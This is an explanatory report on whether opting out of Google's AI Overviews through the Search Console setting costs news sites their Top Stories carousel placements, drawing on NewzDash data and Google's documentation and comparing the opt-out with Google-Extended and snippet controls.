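# Whether opting out of Google's AI features costs a site its Top Stories placement

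## What did the July 2026 report say?

Since June 2026, Google has offered website owners a setting that removes their pages from the AI-written parts of Google Search but keeps them in the rest. That summer, Google also began putting news headlines inside some of those AI-written parts. On 28 July, John Shehata (2026) wrote in *Top Stories in AI Overviews* that a news site using the setting will therefore probably lose some of its headline placements too. Google had not confirmed this as of 1 December 2026.

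### The parts of Google Search involved

A Google results page combines several kinds of results. Google's guide for web developers lists the common ones: text results (titled links with a short extract, once known as "blue links"), image results, video results, results with extras such as review stars, and groups of related questions. The mix changes with the query, device, country and language. To find out how common a particular layout is, an outsider has to collect many results pages and count how often it appears. Shehata's firm, NewzDash, does this for news searches.

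Top Stories is one of these blocks, a row of recent news headlines with images, publisher names and links. Google may show it when its systems detect that a search is about news, and those systems also choose the articles. Publishers do not have to apply, because Google automatically considers any that produce good material and follow its news content policies.

An AI Overview is an AI-written summary, with links to sources, that Google shows on some results pages. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, a help page for searchers, says that a summary appears when Google's systems judge that generative AI would be especially helpful, and warns that the summaries can contain mistakes. Searchers cannot turn the feature off, but after each search they can pick a "Web" filter that leaves only text links. AI Overviews have more than 2.5 billion users a month, according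 to *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, Google's June announcement of the new setting.

AI Mode is Google's conversational search page, where AI generates the whole answer. Google says AI Mode splits a question into subtopics, searches for all of them at once and then takes follow-up questions. The carousels Shehata wrote about appeared in AI Overviews, so AI Mode is relevant here mainly because the same setting covers it.

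The setting also applies to Discover, Google's feed of articles on mobile devices. Google fills the feed according to readers' interests, such as a sports team or a favourite news site, without their having to search. Some items now come with AI-written summaries.

Site owners find the AI opt-out in Search Console, Google's free tool for viewing search data and changing settings. Google's *About Search Console* lists the main data: how often a site appears in Search, for which queries, and how often searchers click through. The AI opt-out is the "exclude" choice in Search Console's Search generative AI control. It removes a site's links and content from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover.

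### How headlines came to sit inside the summaries

For a while, Top Stories stood at the top of the page when news broke, and an AI Overview tended to appear only later. That began to change in March 2026. Search Engine Roundtable's *AI Overviews Showing For Breaking News More Often And Above Top Stories* (2026) described summaries appearing above Top Stories on searches for fresh news. Five days later, the same trade site's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026) reported NewzDash figures showing that these summaries were still uncommon. AI Overviews appeared on fewer than 6% of the breaking news and major headline queries that NewzDash tracked, compared with more than 60% of the health queries.

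*Google adds Top Stories links to many news-related AI summaries* (Charlotte Tobitt, 2026) reports that in June Google began placing the Top Stories row inside the AI Overview on some searches (an embedded carousel) instead of in its own block on the page (a standalone carousel). NewzDash never saw both carousels on one results page, so publishers gain a more prominent position but not a second one.

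Google has moved news around its results page before. In May 2007 it launched Universal Search, which Google (2007) presented as a way to bring news, video, images, maps and books into a single set of results. Until then, searchers found news through Google's separate news search or in a small box, the "OneBox", above the ten regular results. The journalist Danny Sullivan, in Search Engine Land's *Google Launches "Universal Search" & Blended Results*, called the launch "the most radical change to its search results ever" and explained that a group of news links now took one of the ten regular positions, wherever Google judged it most relevant, and replaced an ordinary web page. Marissa Mayer, then a Google vice president, told Sullivan that people had clicked on the OneBoxes less than on the results below them because the boxes were less relevant.

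Greg Jarboe, a search marketing veteran, drew the parallel in Search Engine Journal's *What Top Stories Inside AI Overviews Means For Publishers And Brands* (2026). He and Shehata had sat on a conference panel in 2006 about "vertical creep", the trade's term at the time for specialised results such as news spreading into the main list. The parallel holds for the layout, since both times Google moved news from its own box into the part of the page it wanted people to read, but not for what publishers could do about it. In 2007 the news links moved into the main list of results, where practically every publisher wanted to be, and displaced other web pages from the top ten. In 2026 they moved into text that Google's AI writes from publishers' own reporting. Many publishers resent that text, and Google was just then giving them a way to opt out of it.

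Jarboe guesses that Google did it to make readers trust the summary more by naming newsrooms in it. A simpler explanation is that Google was experimenting with new link designs for its AI features, as it said in its June announcement.

### Who reported it, and on what evidence

Shehata is the founder and chief executive of NewzDash. He was previously vice president of audience development strategy at Condé Nast, where he oversaw search engine optimisation (SEO, the work of getting pages to do well in search results) for 16 brands, including *Vogue*, *Wired* and *The New Yorker*. He also founded GDdash, which sells analytics for Discover, and a conference on SEO for newsrooms.

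NewzDash sells visibility tracking to news publishers, so it stands to gain if placements look valuable and unstable. Shehata advised publishers to check several things before opting out, including how often their pages appear in AI Overviews, which he said NewzDash tracks. His interest is a reason for care with the frequency figures, which outsiders cannot easily reproduce. It matters much less for the inference about the opt-out, which rests on the wording of a public Google help page.

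Shehata first reported the finding in a LinkedIn post, writing that nearly one in six US trending-news queries "now place Top Stories inside AI Overviews". The full article gave more careful figures of about 15% of results in the US and 17% in the UK, counting only tracked trending-news results in which Google showed Top Stories.

Matt G. Southern, a senior news writer at the trade site Search Engine Journal, covered the article the day it came out. His story, *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot*, described what NewzDash sells and noted that Shehata had not given the sample size, the number of searches or the dates. Two days later, Tobitt reported some of these details in Press Gazette, a British publication about the news business. The analysis covered more than 17 million Top Stories from over 40 countries in the 30 days to 28 July. Only the US and the UK had embedded carousels.

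Press Gazette also ran its own searches on 30 July. "Burnham social care" produced an embedded carousel at the first attempt, with articles from the BBC, *The Guardian* and *Caring Times*, and "funeral director sentencing" produced another. Two searches can't show how often the format appears, but they do confirm, independently of NewzDash, that it exists. Kyle Sutton, head of SEO at *The Washington Post*, commented under Shehata's post that "we're all seeing it a lot more often". Southern quoted the remark in a follow-up on 1 August, Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (2026), and rightly treated it as anecdote.

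None of this coverage included a test of the opt-out. Southern, Tobitt and Jarboe relayed Shehata's interpretation of the opt-out, and Southern added only that Google's help page did not settle the question.

### The claim and how to read it

Shehata bases the argument on *Search generative AI control*, Google's help page for the setting, where the company states that links to an excluded site will not appear in its generative AI features. AI Overviews are one of those features, and an embedded carousel is a set of publishers' links inside an AI Overview, so an excluded site's links should not appear in the carousel. The argument's weak point is that Google wrote the rule for whole features and did not mention a Top Stories row inside one.

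Shehata claimed that a site using the AI opt-out would probably drop out of a Top Stories carousel shown inside an AI Overview, but his confidence varied a little through the article. Near the top he wrote that opting out "may also cost" publishers this placement, further down that they would "almost certainly" lose it, and at the end that they "likely" would. His most careful wording called the claim "a high-confidence interpretation, not a directly confirmed result" until Google confirmed it or a publisher ran a controlled test. He said that NewzDash would test it too.

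Southern's headline was accurate, because "a Google Top Stories spot" means one placement among several, but a hurried reader could wrongly conclude that a site that opts out of AI loses Top Stories altogether. His follow-up made that mistake even easier by saying that "opting out of AI could mean opting out of Top Stories", though he later limited the point to carousels inside AI Overviews.

Shehata wrote that opted-out sites should remain eligible for standalone Top Stories carousels, because Google says it does not use the setting as a ranking or inclusion signal in other parts of Search. In his data, over four-fifths of the tracked trending-news results with Top Stories in each country still had the standalone form.

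Suppose a regional newspaper opts out. It can still appear in a standalone carousel when someone searches for a local story. But if someone searches for "funeral director sentencing" and Google puts the carousel inside an AI Overview, the newspaper is probably missing, even if Google would otherwise have picked its article. It can't count on a standalone carousel further down the page to make up for the loss, since the two never appeared together in NewzDash's data. Google might fill the embedded carousel with other publishers or move it back out of the summary, but as Shehata noted, it has not documented which. The claim covers a minority of news searches, but on those searches the site could be left with no Top Stories placement.

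Shehata was just as concerned about another confusion, between the AI opt-out and Google-Extended. Google-Extended is a token that site owners can block in robots.txt, the file that gives instructions to web crawlers. Blocking it limits some uses of their pages for training AI models and for grounding, which means basing an AI-generated answer on retrieved pages. It does not affect inclusion in Google Search. Many publishers block it because they believe this removes them from AI Overviews, a mistake that Jarboe called "the default assumption across the industry" in Search Engine Journal. A newsroom that has only blocked Google-Extended is still in AI Overviews and remains eligible for both kinds of carousel.

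## How often does Top Stories appear inside an AI Overview?

NewzDash found that roughly one in six Top Stories carousels on trending-news searches in the US and the UK appeared inside an AI Overview in July 2026. Shehata put the rate at 15.5% in the US and 17.46% in the UK. The rest were standalone carousels, and no results page NewzDash tracked had both forms. Pages it didn't track might have both, but even a fairly rare overlap would probably have appeared in a dataset this large.

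### What the percentages count

The 15.5% is a share of the results pages that had Top Stories, not of all news searches. Suppose NewzDash tracked 2,000 trending searches and Google showed Top Stories on 1,000 of them. If 155 of those carousels were inside an AI Overview, the embedded rate would be 15.5%, but only 7.75% of all 2,000 searches would have shown an embedded carousel. NewzDash has not published how many of its tracked searches showed Top Stories, so outsiders can't calculate the actual share of all tracked searches. That share could be close to 15.5% if Google shows Top Stories on nearly every trending search, and far lower if it doesn't.

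Several accounts omitted this condition, beginning with Shehata's own LinkedIn post, which gave the figure as a share of all trending-news queries. The line under the headline of Jarboe's Search Engine Journal article also omitted it, although Jarboe stated it correctly further down. Southern quoted the LinkedIn sentence in his Search Engine Journal follow-up and then corrected it.

NewzDash did not publish the share of AI Overviews that contain Top Stories links. The headline on Tobitt's Press Gazette story, which refers to Top Stories links in "many news-related AI summaries", can easily be misread as describing that share. In the example above, half of the AI Overviews would contain a carousel if 310 of the 2,000 searches produced an AI Overview, but only a fifth would if 775 did.

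NewzDash also picked only trending searches, those about stories in the news at the time. The 15.5% doesn't cover other searches that bring visitors to a newspaper, such as those for its name, a recipe or an article from three years ago.

### Differences between news categories

The rates varied far more between subjects than between the two countries. The table gives Shehata's full breakdown for July. Its last column shows a different measure, the share of tracked queries with any AI Overview in March, before Google began embedding carousels. Those figures are from NewzDash, as reported by Search Engine Roundtable.

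| Category | US, July: share of Top Stories carousels inside an AI Overview | UK, July: share of Top Stories carousels inside an AI Overview | March: share of queries with any AI Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 35.05% | 31.52% | 24.19% |
| World | 31.79% | 18.90% | 16.86% |
| Sports | 16.45% | 21.05% | 21.51% |
| National | 20.82% | 16.07% | 14.40% |
| Technology | 18.25% | 11.09% | 38.23% |
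| Business | 17.54% | 17.30% | 36.58% |
| Breaking news and major headlines | 11.19% | 15.91% | 5.38% |
| Health | 1.52% | 0.00% | 60.51% |
| Science | 1.09% | no figure | no figure |

The oddest result is for health, which had by far the most AI Overviews in March but almost no embedded carousels in July, so Google can't simply be adding a carousel to every AI Overview. Shehata listed possible reasons for the differences, including what searchers want, how fresh and how sensitive the topic is, and which sources are available, but said he needed data over a longer period to choose between them.

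None of these easily explains the health figure. A shortage of fresh articles is unlikely, because the July rates count only pages where Google found enough news to show Top Stories. Google may be more careful with medical subjects, but that would not obviously explain the equally low US rate for science, since most science news is not especially sensitive.

The UK had a higher overall rate than the US, but it was ahead in only two of the eight categories with figures for both countries, sports and breaking news. Its overall lead must come from those two or from a different mix of searches. In the US, six of the nine categories were above the overall rate of 15.5%. If that rate combines the nine categories, the three low ones (breaking news, health and science) must make up a large part of what NewzDash tracks.

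The rate for a publisher's own subject is a better guide than the national rate. If a US entertainment site appears in 100 Top Stories carousels on trending searches, about 35 of them might be inside AI Overviews, compared with one or two for a health site.

The table also suggests that AI Overviews became more common on news searches between March and July. An embedded carousel always sits inside an AI Overview, so at least 11.19% of US breaking-news pages with Top Stories had an AI Overview in July, compared with 5.38% of breaking-news queries in March. The US embedded rate in July was also higher than the March AI Overview rate for entertainment, world and national news. The March count included queries without Top Stories, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the direction fits Tobitt's observation that Google is using AI Overviews more for breaking news.

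An older count from another tracking firm supports this. In News Dashboard's *Inside the UK's Google News Year 2025*, only 1,673 of 46,989 UK results pages (3.56%) in a category called Top Stories had an AI Overview of any kind. NewzDash's UK rate for embedded carousels alone was almost five times as high in July 2026. The firms tracked different searches, and News Dashboard seems to use "Top Stories" as the name of a group of search terms, so some of its pages may not have had the carousel. But the gap is so wide that these differences probably don't explain all of it.

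The kinds of searches that produce AI Overviews may also have changed. In News Dashboard's data, AI Overviews were most common for abstract terms that call for background. They appeared on all 28 results pages for "sectarian" and 36 of the 38 for "european", but only 41 of the 258 for "guilty". By July 2026, Press Gazette could search for "funeral director sentencing", an ordinary court story, and get an AI Overview with headlines inside it.

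It is unclear how much further AI Overviews have spread through news. Tobitt cites a figure from Semrush, which makes search marketing software, that 47% of all Google results pages have an AI Overview. The matching July figure for news would have to include pages with a standalone carousel below the AI Overview, and NewzDash did not publish a figure for those pages.

### Limits of the sample

The details Tobitt obtained only partly fill the gap that Search Engine Journal pointed out in Shehata's article. The total of 17 million Top Stories covers all the countries together, and the US and UK shares are not public. It is also unclear whether "Top Stories" here means whole carousels or the individual articles in them. If it means articles, the number of results pages would be several times smaller.

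The reliability of the smaller differences depends on the sample size in each country. If NewzDash had counted 1,000 random carousels in each country, the margin of error on each rate would be a little over two percentage points, and the two-point gap between the US and the UK could easily be chance. With 10,000 in each country, the margin would shrink to about 0.7 points, and chance would be unlikely to explain the gap. Since the total was 17 million, the national samples were probably large, so chance probably doesn't distort the overall rates much.

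The rates for individual categories are less certain because any category could have a small sample. The UK's 0.00% for health might mean none out of thousands or none out of 20. If the true rate were 10%, a random sample of 20 would still contain no embedded carousels about one time in eight.

Even a large sample would be misleading if the choice of searches were skewed. NewzDash has not explained how it decides that a search is trending, or whether it weights searches by how many people make them. If Google embeds the carousel mostly on the biggest stories, readers would see it at a rate higher than 15.5%, and at a lower rate if it appears mostly on minor ones.

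Google began embedding carousels in June, so the 30-day window covers an early stage of the rollout. If the format was still spreading in July, the average for the month would be lower than the rate on 28 July. Shehata wrote of "a growing share" of results, and Kyle Sutton of *The Washington Post* had the same impression, but NewzDash has not published week-by-week rates. Sutton's comment supports the claim of growth but is not evidence for or against the 15.5% figure.

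### Google's changes to the carousel

Google announced a very similar feature two months before NewzDash's report, without calling it Top Stories. In a 27 May post, *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*, Google wrote that people asking about a "developing topic" would start to see "a prominent carousel" of timely articles on some searches. In its example, a question about Super El Niños, the AI response gave a little context and then a row of links. Press Gazette found nearly the same layout in July, with an introductory sentence above the headlines. This is probably the carousel NewzDash counted, since the timing and layout match, although Google has not said so.

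Google wrote that it wanted to make timely articles more visible "on a wider range of queries", which suggests that some searches with a Top Stories carousel inside the AI Overview previously had no Top Stories. NewzDash's data can't separate these from searches where Google moved an existing carousel into the summary, because it counts each as one embedded carousel. A site that opted out would lose an existing placement only where Google had moved the carousel, and would otherwise miss a new opportunity.

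The same post announced a similar-looking carousel for forum and social media posts, with a search about Chonkers the sea lion as the example. Anyone counting news carousels has to distinguish between the two.

In August, Google extended the format to AI Mode. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Also Gains Link Carousels For Developing Topics* quoted Robby Stein of Google, who wrote on X that the carousels were live there and "already in AI Overviews". NewzDash's July rates cover only AI Overviews.

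A larger set of changes followed on 15 October, when Budaraju (2026), in *More ways to connect with the web from Search*, announced clearer links and more context about sources for both AI features. According to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Updates Links In AI Mode & AI Overviews Again*, Google was adding links to its AI answers, placing some of them higher up, and making links to related articles more prominent. For certain queries, it would single out one or two pages as the right ones to visit. Most importantly for news sites, it was expanding the carousels of timely articles to more regions and languages.

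NewzDash's finding that only the US and the UK had embedded carousels is probably out of date after that expansion. The extent of the expansion is less clear. *Google expands visibility of news links in AI-powered search results* (Geo News, 2026), a report from the news agency AFP, described it as worldwide, whereas *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites* (Schwartz and Gangwar, 2026) mentioned only more regions and languages. One of Schwartz's example images shows a carousel in India.

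AFP also placed the cards "directly below" AI Overviews, while Shehata placed them inside. The headlines appear under AI-written text either way, but the difference matters because the opt-out covers only what is inside the AI feature. Stein's wording supports Shehata, as does Google's description in May of an AI response that includes the carousel.

According to Gangwar, the October update will also make the carousels give priority to a searcher's preferred sources, the sites that person has picked in Google's settings. Two people who type the same words may therefore see different headlines. Schwartz reported that, according to Google, the number of people using this option had grown more than sevenfold. A tracking firm that searches without any preferences could still count how often the carousel appears, but its record of whose articles are in it would be less accurate.

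Google gave no figure in any of these announcements for how often the carousel appears, and NewzDash's July rates seem to be the only published count. The format is now in more countries, and possibly on more searches in the US and the UK, so those rates are best treated as describing the first weeks of the rollout. Publishers can learn more about their own pages from Search Console, which has shown site owners their clicks and click-through rate from the two AI features since 1 December, and Google plans to add their share of AI impressions (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*).

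## What does Google's AI opt-out do?

Site owners can opt out of Google's AI features on a Search Console settings page called "Search generative AI". Opting out removes a site's links from those features and stops Google from using the site's pages to write the AI answers.

### The three options

In Search Console, a "property" is a site, or part of one, that an owner has registered and can manage separately. Google offers three options for each property. "Include" lets Google show the property's pages as links in its AI features and use them to help ground the responses. "Exclude" prevents both. "Inherit" gives the property the same setting as a larger one that contains it. The default is "Inherit" if there is a larger property and "Include" otherwise.

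A publisher that has never opened the settings page is therefore included by default. Google now tells site owners in its guide to AI features that their sites are eligible only if the Search Console setting includes them. Google must also have indexed the page and be allowed to show it with a snippet, the short extract under a search result. As late as July, Google's *AI features and your website* listed only the indexing and snippet conditions and said there were no others. Google has since replaced that page with a redirect to the guide, as Schwartz (2026) reported on 2 December in *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation*.

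When Google grounds a response, its ranking systems retrieve relevant, recent pages from the Search index. Its AI systems then use those pages to write the response, and Google links to some of them. An owner can't exclude a site from only one of these steps, so a publisher that wants the links but not the summary has to accept both or neither.

Google tells sites that opt out, "You won't receive any traffic or impressions from these features." It also warns that other sites' content will remain in the AI features and may resemble the excluded site's own. This matters for news because newsrooms often rewrite each other's stories within the hour. If a newspaper that has opted out breaks a story, Google can still summarise the facts it uncovered by using other sites' rewrites, and link to those instead of the newspaper's own pages.

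### What the setting leaves alone

On the help page, Google says it does not use the control as "a ranking or inclusion signal affecting other parts of Search". A ranking signal helps Google order results, and an inclusion signal helps it decide whether a page appears at all. When Google announced the control in June, it made the promise only about ranking. The wider promise is more useful to news publishers because Top Stories has few places, so getting in matters more than the exact position. But both promises cover only Search outside the AI features, so it is unclear whether they apply to a Top Stories row inside an AI Overview.

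Outsiders can't easily check Google's promise, because rankings change all the time for other reasons. The UK's competition regulator also forbids Google to penalise sites for opting out.

Google can still use an excluded site's pages to run Search as a whole, for example to help its systems understand the language of queries and web pages. The setting has no effect on AI training, and it doesn't override an owner's decision to take part in Google Ads or Merchant Center, Google's service for product listings. In Discover it applies only to the generative AI features, so ordinary article cards should appear as before.

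The list of covered features may get longer. Google writes above it, "We expect to update this list over time as we develop Google Search." The help page doesn't explain whether a site that has already opted out would automatically be opted out of new features, though that is the natural reading. Even if the list doesn't change, a site owner can end up giving up more over time, because Google can add things to a listed feature, as it did with the news carousels.

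Google says it excludes content within one or two days after a site opts out, though some pages may take longer because copies remain in its systems. By then most breaking stories have stopped trending, so a newsroom can't sensibly switch the setting on and off for individual stories. Google gives no separate estimate for how quickly a site returns after opting back in.

### How a newspaper and its opinion section can differ

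Suppose a newspaper registers its whole domain as one property and the folder containing its opinion pages as another. Google calls the domain the parent and the opinion section the child. The child follows the parent's setting unless someone changes its own, so by default, excluding the domain removes both the paper's news and its opinion columns from the AI features.

If the opinion editor disagrees, anyone with owner access to the opinion property can set it to "include", which makes the columns eligible again while the news stays out. The paper could also keep its news in the AI features and withhold only the columns. Once the opinion section has its own setting, later changes to the domain's setting no longer affect it.

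Suppose the paper also registers a folder for a single columnist inside the opinion section. Under Google's rule, a property inherits from its closest parent that has its own setting. The columnist's folder therefore follows the opinion section if that section has its own setting, and otherwise follows the domain.

At a large publisher, different teams may manage different properties, so the head office could believe the whole site had opted out when one section had not. Google addressed this in early October, when it added a line about a new notice to the help page. According to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice*, owners of the top-level domain property now see the notice when a child property overrides the parent. It appears on the control's own page, so someone has to open that page to see it.

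A publisher can also miss part of its site by changing the setting on the wrong type of property. A domain property covers a domain and all its subdomains, while a URL-prefix property covers only addresses that start with an exact string of characters. A prefix property for the "www" version of the newspaper's address doesn't cover the version without "www" or an opinion section on its own subdomain. A publisher that wants to opt out its whole site is safer changing the setting on the domain property and then checking for overrides.

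Google's own examples for the control include folders inside folders, and Google tells owners that they can change the setting for a child property "and its subpages". This contradicts *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*, an article on the marketing news site PPC Land, which says the control works on an entire site and not on folders. The control lacks a simple switch for single articles, which the UK regulator has told Google to provide by March 2027.

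Control by section could help a newspaper whose folders match its subjects. NewzDash found almost no embedded carousels on health searches but many on entertainment searches, so a paper could exclude its health pages with little risk to its Top Stories placements and leave its entertainment pages in.

### From a UK test to every site

Google first publicly raised the idea of letting sites opt out specifically of its generative AI features when the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a consultation on new rules for Google Search. In *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*, Google said it was exploring such an opt-out, and that any new control had to be simple and must not break Search. In February 2026 a senior Google executive told a publishing conference in London that building the opt-out was a huge engineering challenge, according to PPC Land. Google would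 have to keep pages out of its AI features while indexing and ranking them normally everywhere else.

Less than four months later, on 3 June, Google began testing the control with a subset of UK site owners. It took effect on 17 June, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls* (2026), which describes the newly published help page. Only UK sites had access at that point.

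Owners of American sites began to notice the setting in early July. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative AI Controls Rolling Out Beyond UK Sites* includes several of their posts, one of them from someone who had found it on a handful of properties but not on others. The trade site's own Search Console account gained the setting overnight. When Shehata published his article on 28 July, the setting was still rolling out to "a subset of website owners", according to Google's help page, so some of the publishers he was warning couldn't have opted out.

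Google finished rolling out the opt-out to all websites worldwide on 31 August, according to a note it added to its help page, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide* confirmed that Google added the same date to its June announcement. So when Google expanded its news carousels to more regions and languages in October, publishers there already had the opt-out.

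Alongside the opt-out control, Google released a way for sites to see what they would give up by using it. *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) presented separate reports for Search and Discover, which show how often a site's pages appear in the AI features. These impressions also count towards the site's overall performance report, so a publisher that opts out should expect its total impressions to fall even if nothing changes in ordinary results. That fall alone isn't a sign that Google has demoted the site.

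### Why blocking Google-Extended doesn't remove a site

Google-Extended is almost three years older than the AI opt-out and has a different purpose. Romain (2023) announced it in *An update on web publisher controls* as a way for publishers to manage whether their sites help improve Bard, the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini, and Vertex AI, which developers use to build Google's models into their own software.

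Googlebot, Google's main crawler for Search, visits websites and copies their pages as usual. Google then checks each site's robots.txt file for rules addressed to Google-Extended, which limit what Google may do with the copies. There is no separate Google-Extended crawler, so the name never appears in a site's server logs, according to *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026). A publisher can apply the rules to the whole site or only to certain paths, for example to withhold new reporting but offer its archive.

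Under the rules, Google may not use the pages to train future Gemini models for the Gemini apps and Vertex AI, or to ground answers in those products. AI Overviews and AI Mode are part of Search, and Google grounds their answers in the ordinary Search index. An article on a site that blocks Google-Extended is still in that index, so Google can summarise it in an AI Overview and link to it. Google can also show the article in Top Stories, and says it does not rank a site lower for blocking Google-Extended.

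The mistake is easy to make because Google uses "grounding" for what both controls restrict, but in different products. The AI opt-out's help page also directs owners to Google-Extended if they want to limit training of the models that write responses in Search. Blocking the token therefore affects AI Overviews, but only by limiting what the model learns in advance. A model never trained on a newspaper can still receive that newspaper's latest article from the index when someone searches. For news, this retrieval matters more than training, since the events are usually newer than the model.

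Rijo cites a finding by BuzzStream, which sells digital PR software, that AI answers still cited 92.3% of the leading news sites that blocked Google-Extended. The figure is consistent with Google's account but is weak evidence for it, because BuzzStream pooled citations from ChatGPT, Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode. A site could therefore count without ever appearing in an AI Overview. Google's documentation is stronger evidence that blocking Google-Extended doesn't keep sites out of AI Overviews.

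The misunderstanding could affect many newsrooms. In December 2025, BuzzStream found that 46 of 100 leading UK and US news sites blocked the token. American publishers were twice as likely to block it as British ones. Some of these sites may have wanted only to limit training, so they were not necessarily mistaken about AI Overviews.

Hangcheng Zhao of Rutgers and Ron Berman of Wharton found that news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly visits within six weeks, as Rijo reports. This doesn't contradict Google's assurance that blocking the Google-Extended token is harmless in Search, because the researchers grouped that token with other companies' crawlers and so can't tell whether blocking it caused any of the loss.

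On 24 November, Google tried to explain the Google-Extended token better by giving it its own page and publishing an explainer on training and grounding. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles, Feedback & AI Training Control* that Google had not changed how it applies the token. Google also plans to support a shared, machine-readable signal that sites could use to state their training preferences. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, is considering the proposal. Because the signal concerns training, it wouldn't take a site out of AI Overviews either.

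### The older controls and their costs

Before June, a publisher could leave AI Overviews only by giving up something in ordinary search. Google defended this in *AI features and your website*, writing that AI is "built into Search and integral to how Search functions". It therefore referred site owners to the existing Search controls.

The mildest of these controls restrict snippets, the text extracts Google shows from a page. If an owner adds a "nosnippet" rule to a page's code, or to the header the server sends with the page, Google shows no snippet for it. The rule also removes the page from Google's AI features, which include only pages eligible for a snippet. "Data-nosnippet" blocks only marked passages, so the rest of the page can still appear in an AI Overview. "Max-snippet" limits the snippet's length.

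Harsher controls remove pages from Search itself. A "noindex" rule removes a page from Google's results, and blocking Googlebot in robots.txt stops Google from crawling the page for Search.

| Control | Where it applies | What it stops | Cost in ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI opt-out ("exclude") | A site, or a section registered in Search Console | Links and grounding in AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover's AI features | None, according to Google |
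| Google-Extended | A site, or chosen paths | Training of future Gemini models, and grounding in the Gemini apps and Vertex AI | None, according to Google |
| nosnippet | A page | Text extracts, and with them the page's eligibility for AI features in Search | The result has no extract to attract readers |
| data-nosnippet | A passage | Use of that passage in extracts, including in AI features | Google has less text to choose an extract from |
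| noindex | A page | Any appearance in Search, including AI features | The page disappears from results, including Top Stories |
| Blocking Googlebot | A site, or chosen paths | Crawling for Search, and so the use of new articles in AI features | New articles lose practically all visibility, including in Top Stories |

The AI opt-out is also quicker and easier to apply across a large site than the rules inside pages. Google detects a new nosnippet rule only when it next crawls the page, which it says can take several days to several months. The wait is probably shorter for new articles on news sites, which Google crawls often, but it could be much longer for their archives. Google usually rereads robots.txt within 24 hours, so a change to Google-Extended also takes effect quickly.

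Combining the older controls can stop one of them from working. Google's *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications* explains that Google can follow the rules on a page only if its crawler may open that page. If an owner adds noindex to a page and also blocks Googlebot from it, Google can't read the noindex rule.

A newspaper can use the AI opt-out and Google-Extended together, and it needs both if it wants to stay in ordinary results, leave Google's AI answers and limit the training of Gemini on its work. Even then, it can't undo past training. Rijo reports that Google told the CMA it was not feasible to remove content already in its search AI models, and the regulator has not required Google to do so.

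## Would an opted-out site lose its Top Stories placement?

An opted-out site would probably lose its Top Stories placement, but only where Google puts the carousel inside an AI Overview. Google's published rules suggest this, although Google had not confirmed it by 1 December 2026 and nobody seems to have published a test. The size of the loss depends on what Google shows on the page after it removes the site, which Google hasn't explained either.

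### The inference and its weak step

Under Google's rule, an excluded site's links do not appear in AI Overviews. Shehata reasons that an embedded carousel consists of such links, so the site's headlines should not appear there either.

Google says on its help page that opting out stops a site's content from being visible in the AI features, "including being linked to within these features". Google seems to enforce this for ordinary source links. *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* (Shepard, 2026) reports that one site's source links vanished within an hour of its opting out.

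The weak step is the claim that the carousel counts as part of the AI Overview. It certainly looks like part of it. In *Top Stories roll out in Google AI Overviews*, Schwartz describes the headlines as being within the AI Overviews section and reports that a Google spokesperson confirmed the format was fully live for mobile users in the US. But Google could still treat the carousel as ordinary Top Stories displayed in that section, which would make it one of the "other parts of Search" that the opt-out leaves alone. Google's help page doesn't settle this, because it lists only whole features.

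There is a case for treating the row as ordinary Top Stories, because a publisher that objects to Google summarising its work may not object to a headline that links to it. Google already makes a similar exception for Merchant Center and Google Ads, so a shop that opts out can presumably still have its advertisements or product listings appear in an AI Overview. Google could make the same kind of exception for headlines.

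The comparison with shops is not very close, though. The exception applies when a site owner has chosen to join a service, and publishers don't sign up for Top Stories. On its help page, Google also treats links and grounding separately, and excludes an opted-out site from both. A headline in the carousel would still be a link within the feature, even if Google's AI never used the article to write the summary.

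Google's May announcement also supports Shehata, since it presented the carousel as part of an AI response. Google said in the same post that links from a reader's preferred sources would carry a label in AI responses "just like in Top Stories", which suggests that it regarded Top Stories as separate from those responses. This is only modest evidence, because Google was explaining the feature to searchers, not defining what the opt-out covers.

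Shehata's reading is therefore more likely. If he were wrong, Google would have to be making an exception for news headlines that it didn't mention on the page describing its exception for shops and advertisers.

### Why a site can be eligible and still not appear

An opted-out site should remain eligible for standalone carousels, but that means only that Google may choose its articles when it shows one.

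For each search, Google decides whether to show Top Stories, where to put it and which articles to include. If Shehata is right, opting out affects which articles Google can include when Top Stories appears inside an AI Overview. Google has not said whether opting out can also change where it puts Top Stories.

If the Top Stories row stays inside the AI Overview, an opted-out site's article can still appear in the ordinary text results, where it competes with other kinds of pages on the subject.

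An excluded site has even fewer alternatives in AI Mode, where the carousels also appear inside the AI responses, according to *Google Brings Developing-Topic Link Carousels To AI Mode* (Southern, 2026). Since AI generates the whole answer there, a standalone carousel has no obvious place. Any loss in AI Mode would add to the losses calculated below, which cover only AI Overviews.

### What could happen to 1,000 placements

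Suppose a US news site would appear in 1,000 Top Stories carousels on trending searches if it didn't opt out. At NewzDash's overall rate of 15.5%, 155 of those carousels would be inside AI Overviews and 845 would be standalone. The opt-out shouldn't affect the 845 standalone carousels. The table shows what could happen to the other 155.

| What Google shows on the 155 searches | Placements kept out of 1,000 | Placements lost |
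|---|---|---|
| The embedded carousel without the site | 845 | 155 |
| A standalone carousel that includes the site | 1,000 | None, but the 155 may be lower on the page |
| An embedded carousel without the site and a standalone one with it | 1,000 | None, but the 155 may be lower on the page |
| No Top Stories carousel | 845 | 155 |
| The embedded carousel with the site still in it | 1,000 | None, and Shehata's inference is wrong |

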